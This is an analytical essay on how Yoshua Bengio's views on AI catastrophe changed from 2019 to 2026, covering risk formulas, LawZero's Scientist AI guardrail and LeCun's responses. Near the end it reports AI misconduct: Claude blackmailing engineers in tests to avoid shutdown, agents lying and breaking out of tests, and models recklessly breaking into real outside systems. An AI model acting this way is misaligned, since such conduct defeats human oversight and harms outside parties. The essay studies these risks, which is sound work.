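In 2019 Bengio already accepted a mild form of the claim about safety. Only the claim about timing was new. A formula in his FAQ shows how much difference timing can make. He asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming no relevant new regulation. *P*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that, within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. *P*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that someone then deliberately gives one a catastrophic goal. *P*<sub>C</sub> is the probability that someone instructs one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *P*<sub>D</sub> is the probability that existing defences prevent a catastrophe anyway. The overall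 risk is roughly:

*P*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)) × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>)

Bengio let readers choose their own values for the probabilities. If *P*<sub>B</sub> is 0.2, and *P*<sub>C</sub> and *P*<sub>D</sub> are both 0.5, the risk is 0.3 × *P*<sub>A</sub>. Someone who gives superhuman AI a 2% chance of arriving in ten years then gets a risk of 0.6%. With a 50% chance and the other values unchanged, the risk is 15%.

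The formula covers only ten years, though, so a low *P*<sub>A</sub> may only mean that the danger comes later. Russell could therefore be alarmed in 2019 without believing that the danger was close. A distant danger justifies calm only if something improves in the meantime, and Bengio had thought that it would. He expected large benefits from AI long before it became dangerous. He also imagined that human-level AI would work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance. ChatGPT weakened both assumptions, because the danger now seemed close and the dangerous systems might be improved versions of existing ones.

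Bengio also became less confident about safety. In 2019 he had thought it reasonable to expect a solution eventually, but by autumn 2023 he was saying that researchers did not have "the inkling of a way" to build such AI in a convincingly safe manner. Some of this change came from his reading, and some probably came from the shorter deadline, since expecting a solution eventually is much less comforting when it may be needed within five years.

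Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee in July that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. Yet LeCun still disagreed with the other two about the danger. A shorter timeline does not alarm someone who expects the safety problem to be manageable, so Bengio's earlier doubts mattered, even though they had not been enough to alarm him by themselves.

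His argument also depends on how much risk is acceptable. In 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he said that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. By that standard, his June 2019 forecast should already have worried him. If human-level AI was equally likely to arrive in any year between 10 and 100 years away, it had an 11% chance of arriving within 20 years. If its arrival in that period had a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the overall risk would have been above 1%. In the 2019 thread, Bengio had attributed this unwillingness to accept small risks of disaster to Russell without saying whether he shared it.

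In his August 2023 essay, Bengio addressed this question by comparing how two physicists responded to the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio concluded that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that decision-makers should take precautions under uncertainty. He had talked about human-level AI much as Fermi talked about the chain reaction, but by 2023 he was acting more like Szilard.

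### Looking the other way

Bengio wrote that he had been "looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe. He had spent decades on AI research and built his identity around it. He told The New Yorker Radio Hour that researchers find it more "psychologically comfortable" to think their work is good for humanity than to think it could be very destructive.

Comfort may have influenced his forecast. When nobody can know whether human-level AI is 10 or 100 years away, a researcher who enjoys the work can easily act as though it is 100. But comfort can't fully explain his position, because Bengio had at least as much to lose in 2023 as in 2019 and changed his mind anyway. It probably explains the delay better than the change, since he had to see a working machine before he took seriously an argument that Krueger had sent him years before.

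People who have changed their minds tend to remember the change as sharper than it was, and Bengio warned that his own thinking was probably still biased. In his FAQ, he puts the near end of his old forecast for human-level AI at 20 years, but in June 2019 he had said it could take ten, so the later version makes the shift look larger.

He also remembered himself as more naive than he was. In the FAQ, a sceptic objects that trying to prevent risks from superhuman AI is a waste of time before anyone knows what it will look like, and Bengio replies, "I used to think exactly like this". Yet in the thread he had told LeCun that it was not too early to start. He told Obsolete that perhaps even five years earlier he might have said people would just build AI to do what they want, but he had questioned that idea in January 2017. Even his confession about looking the other way is too harsh about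 misuse, which he had repeatedly raised in interviews. He may have been judging his earlier self by how little he acted on such thoughts.

In the same conversation with Obsolete, he said he had realised only "more recently" that someone could still build a dangerous AI after others had learned to build a safe one. He had made that point to LeCun and Russell in September 2019.

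## Which of his 2019 arguments returned in 2023 and after?

Bengio set out his new position in two long blog posts. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May 2023, describes several ways people might end up building an AI that does catastrophic harm. In the FAQ, published a month later, Bengio answers a sceptic's questions. Some of them could have come from LeCun, such as why people can't simply unplug a dangerous AI.

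### Companies, power and reckless people

In the thread, Bengio compared a misaligned AI to a company that acts legally but immorally. By 2023 he had developed the comparison in detail. He argued that society wants companies to provide useful goods without doing harm, which is the spirit of the law. Society can't enforce such a vague goal, so it tells companies to maximise profit within the law, which is the letter. More powerful companies find more loopholes between the two. They can also lobby for laws that suit them, which Bengio likened to *wireheading*. The term comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of its own brain, and keeps pressing until it starves.

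The lobbying example counts against LeCun's reassurance that people can edit a machine's objective, because a company that lobbies is editing its own. It also counts against Bengio's own position in 2019, when he wanted to penalise companies financially for hurting the common good. He later observed that companies will knowingly pollute and pay the fine if it is less than they earn by polluting. The coffee robot behaves the same way when the penalty *c* is too small.

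Bengio repeated, almost unchanged, the argument from his last comment in the thread that misalignment does more damage as agents gain power. In the FAQ, he added that people have coped so far because most of them have comparable intellects, and many weak people can combine against a strong one, as they do in a democracy. He doubted that this would work against something much smarter than everyone.

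Bengio's argument about reckless individuals changed the most. In 2019 he raised it as a further issue and was thinking of people who act out of greed or stupidity. In his May 2023 essay, he described a genocidal person as the simplest route to catastrophe, since one would be enough once a recipe for a rogue AI was public. ChatGPT had made this easier to imagine, because it took instructions in ordinary language and users had found ways around its safeguards within months. Someone had already told a program called Chaos-GPT to destroy humanity, as a joke. Bengio noted that no AI was yet capable enough for such an instruction to matter.

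Bengio was wrong to call the danger a recent realisation that autumn, but part of what he told Obsolete was new. He said that a small minority of people want machines that are smarter than humans, independent of them and interested in their own survival. The culprits he described in 2019 wanted power for themselves or made a mistake. Solving alignment would not stop this minority, because they would get exactly the machine they intended. Bengio thought that working towards such machines should be a crime.

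Bengio moved towards LeCun's view on defensive AIs. He still thought that people would probably need safe, aligned AI before they could rely on it for protection. But he now agreed that a large and varied set of safe AIs should help against a rogue one of similar intelligence, and he wanted an international organisation to build a safe superhuman AI partly for this purpose. He worried most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm and one system pulls far ahead of the rest. LeCun had promised that a specialised guard machine would win if it had similar computing resources, but a machine with a better algorithm could beat it even then.

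### The disputes of 2019 in one formula

The risk formula in the FAQ combines timing (*P*<sub>A</sub>) with three issues from the 2019 thread. There, Bengio worried about deliberate misuse (*P*<sub>B</sub>), Russell and LeCun argued about misalignment (*P*<sub>C</sub>), and LeCun and Zador were confident that defences would hold (*P*<sub>D</sub>).

Suppose the four values are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of neither misuse nor misalignment is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the probability of at least one is 0.44. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.1 = 0.022, or 2.2%. These numbers are only illustrative, but changing them one at a time is instructive:

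| Change | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| No misalignment (*P*<sub>C</sub> = 0) | 1.5% |
| No deliberate misuse (*P*<sub>B</sub> = 0) | 1.0% |
| Defences hold only half the time (*P*<sub>D</sub> = 0.5) | 11% |
| A thousandth as many people have access | 0.003% |

With these values, completely solving the problem Russell and LeCun were debating would leave about two-thirds of the risk. Defences matter a great deal, and Bengio pointed out that society developed its existing ones to protect against humans.

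The last row illustrates his remark that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. If everyone with access independently poses the same small risk, the probability that nobody causes trouble rises from 0.56 to 0.56 to the power of 1/1,000, or about 0.9994, and the overall risk falls about 760-fold. This assumes that the few who keep access are no more dangerous than everyone else. If they are the people who most want power, as Bengio feared in 2019, the benefit is much smaller.

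### What was new in 2023

In the 2019 thread, Bengio reported Russell's argument about instrumental goals without fully adopting it. He adopted it in 2023, writing that self-preservation, power and knowledge are useful for almost any other goal. Gallow and Thorstad have since given reasons to doubt that this helps much in predicting what AI systems will do.

But Bengio had other arguments for the same danger. Someone might program an AI to preserve itself, or competition might favour AIs that do. LeCun and Zador had argued that AI systems lack a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. Bengio thought something like natural selection was already happening. Companies and armies compete, thousands of people make small changes to AI systems, and others copy whatever works best, which may well be the more autonomous systems. This is a good but partial reply, since the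 people doing the copying can also select for obedience, as people did with dogs.

The FAQ lists several obstacles to switching off an AI. Software is easy to copy, an AI might gain power quickly or unnoticed, and people who depend on it might oppose switching it off even if the AI itself doesn't resist.

His policies also became more specific. In 2019 he had suggested that public policy would "maybe" help. In May 2023 he proposed banning autonomy and agency in systems more capable than GPT-4. In June he added that the code and parameters of the most powerful general systems should probably be kept out of public hands. Ideally, neutral international bodies would hold them, combining the roles of CERN (the particle physics laboratory) and the International Atomic Energy Agency. He rejected worldwide surveillance as a way to stop rogue AI, because a government with that much power would mostly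 try to keep it.

The biggest change was that Bengio now preferred AI with no agency at all. By May 2023, the safest AI he could imagine had only a scientific understanding of the world. Russell's approach, which Bengio had praised in the 2019 thread, still produces a machine that acts. In the FAQ, Bengio was "quite confident" that people could build superhuman AIs that only answer questions, although a few answers later he called this an open research problem.

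### Scientist AI

Bengio's preference for AI without goals in the world became his research programme. In 2019 he doubted that anyone could give an AI a reliably good objective, and an AI without such goals doesn't need one.

The kind of caution he had liked in Russell's approach returned in 2024, when he and several colleagues worked on how to bound the probability that an action causes harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under a theory with a 95% probability of being correct, and a 40% chance under a theory with a 5% probability. The weighted average is about 2%, which may look acceptable. A cautious system uses the 40% estimate because the second theory is still plausible, and so rejects the action.

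By April 2025, Bengio was proposing a "Scientist AI" that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own, and that could monitor AI agents (Bengio, 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*). In June he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it. According to Fortune (2025), he said he was responding to evidence of deception, hacking and self-preservation in the leading models.

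LawZero's main theoretical result so far appeared in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that works in three stages:

1. Software labels the training data to separate facts from claims. If someone writes that red is the best colour, the data record only that this person said so. The system can then learn that people say such things without learning to say them itself.
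2. A neural network called the Predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given all the data. It can break a hard question into intermediate statements and judge each one, which also leaves a record that people can inspect.
3. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer or taking an action would cause harm, and blocks it if the odds of harm rise too far above those of doing nothing.

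The guardrail's threshold applies to the logarithm of the odds, so a threshold of 1 blocks any action that multiplies the odds of harm by more than *e*, or about 2.7. It would allow an action that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, which roughly doubles the odds, but block one that raises it from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies them by about ten.

Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A chatbot trained on human approval can learn to flatter, because flattery leads to approval. The Predictor can forecast that an answer would please someone, but its training doesn't reward it for pleasing them.

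LeCun had suggested something similar in 2019, when he said that people could build a second AI to set the first one's objective. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased. His own design also has one AI judge another, but the judge blocks individual actions and need not supply the reward that the agent trains on. This removes much of the pressure toward actions that the judge wrongly approves, but not all of it. If the judge wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, and an agent tries 1,000 different harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent.

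### How strong is the safety argument?

A Predictor counts as dangerous if it would be too likely to cause a specified harm even behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the probability that training produces one is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training error, before training makes some more likely than others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

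Suppose that causing the harm requires a Predictor to understate the danger in 30 separate queries, and that a random Predictor has a 50% chance of doing so in each. Then *R* is 0.5 to the power of 30, or about one in a billion. If training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The theorem would give no useful guarantee if training could multiply *R* by a billion.

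The argument therefore depends almost entirely on *R* and *C* being small, and the case for that is much less formal. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training selects for them. My example made the 30 errors independent, but a single internal tendency to understate harm could produce all of them at once. They answer that such a pattern, whatever its cause, would still be rare among possible Predictors and would make the Predictor less accurate, which training penalises. I find this plausible for random errors but less convincing for a network that has learned a goal of its own.

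Self-fulfilling predictions raise a different problem. Suppose that announcing a 90% chance of a bank run would start one, while announcing 5% would keep everyone calm. Either forecast would prove accurate, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit. This is sensible, but people still have to write those rules and specify which harms the guardrail looks for, which is a smaller version of Bengio's old problem of stating what people want.

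Bengio himself had raised the most practical objection in 2023, which is that a simple program, or wrapper, can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. The wrapper queries the system for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carries out that action, reports the result and queries again. Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor or people who misuse an honest Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

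LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) called the work a "fundamental shift" in developing safe AI. That is premature because the argument is theoretical, and its first stage, labelling data, still has only a list of requirements and no finished algorithm.

Bengio has become much more hopeful. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year and that he was very confident people could build AI without hidden goals. By September, Canada and Germany had committed CAN$300 million to LawZero. Yet The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that he also thought humanity was losing control of AI. In October, he wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that he had "never been more confident" in a path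 to controllable AI, and he called for a slowdown in the same letter.

These statements are compatible, because he is optimistic that a solution exists but worried that companies will build something dangerous before the solution is ready. But he now has a stake in this solution, and he has often warned that researchers easily believe what suits their work.

### LeCun's later position

LeCun changed his mind much less. In June 2023 he and Bengio took opposite sides in a public Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Before the debate, LeCun told The Hub that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He said nobody could yet make human-level AI safe because nobody had invented it, just as nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930. He also argued that if bad people had powerful AI, good people would outnumber them and have more funding and more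 powerful AI.

He also said that if people found they couldn't make such AI safe, they would not build it. His example was the nuclear-powered car, which engineers seriously considered in the 1950s and abandoned as too dangerous. Bengio had already addressed the same claim in the FAQ, using the example of the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere. The difference is probably that the bomb's builders were under wartime pressure to finish first. The situation of AI companies looks more like theirs, since Bengio's October letter describes each company as believing it must get there before the others.

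LeCun did, however, call language models like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe", and he bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. He said he had a potential solution but hadn't built it, so he didn't know whether it worked. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a later talk in which he described this solution as "objective-driven" AI with built-in guardrails that make it safe by construction. In April 2026, Brown University reported his complaint that almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions, which he said "might be dangerous".

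LeCun and Bengio therefore agree on more than their public quarrel suggests. Both think that an AI should predict the consequences of an action before it is allowed to act, and both want guardrails. But LeCun's machine would still pursue an objective, so its guardrails would have to account for cases such as a robot that harms nobody but covers its off switch. In 2019 he considered the debate premature because nobody had a good design for the kind of machine he had in mind, and he has since been working on one.

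LeCun also remains suspicious of companies that warn about their own products. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, he thought such companies were using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*).

### Do trained objectives hold?

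In 2019 LeCun wanted AI systems to have a trainable part in their objective, so that their handlers could teach them to behave. Reinforcement learning from human feedback now does much the same. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests, Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that this method teaches a model to please its human raters, whom it can flatter or deceive. He also wrote that models might acquire self-preservation because it helps with most goals, or because it is everywhere in the human writing they learn to imitate. The second reason wasn't part of Russell's argument. There is some evidence of self-preservation in artificial tests. Goldman notes that, in certain scenarios, Claude tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down.

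Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly supports both Bengio and LeCun. During security exercises, Claude models broke into real outside systems that a configuration error had left within reach. Anthropic found that the models pursued their task recklessly and tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. This supports Bengio's doubt that training reliably teaches a model where to stop. It also counts against LeCun's assumption that only stupid designers would leave out safeguards, since Anthropic had dropped some safety training from one model, partly because employees found the version without it more usable, and later called this a mistake. But newer models misbehaved less in simulations, and more safety training reduced the faulty reasoning, which is roughly the process of correction LeCun had described. The incidents provide no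 evidence of self-preservation, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. They are not strong evidence against it either, because the exercises were about breaking into computers and gave the models little occasion to resist shutdown.
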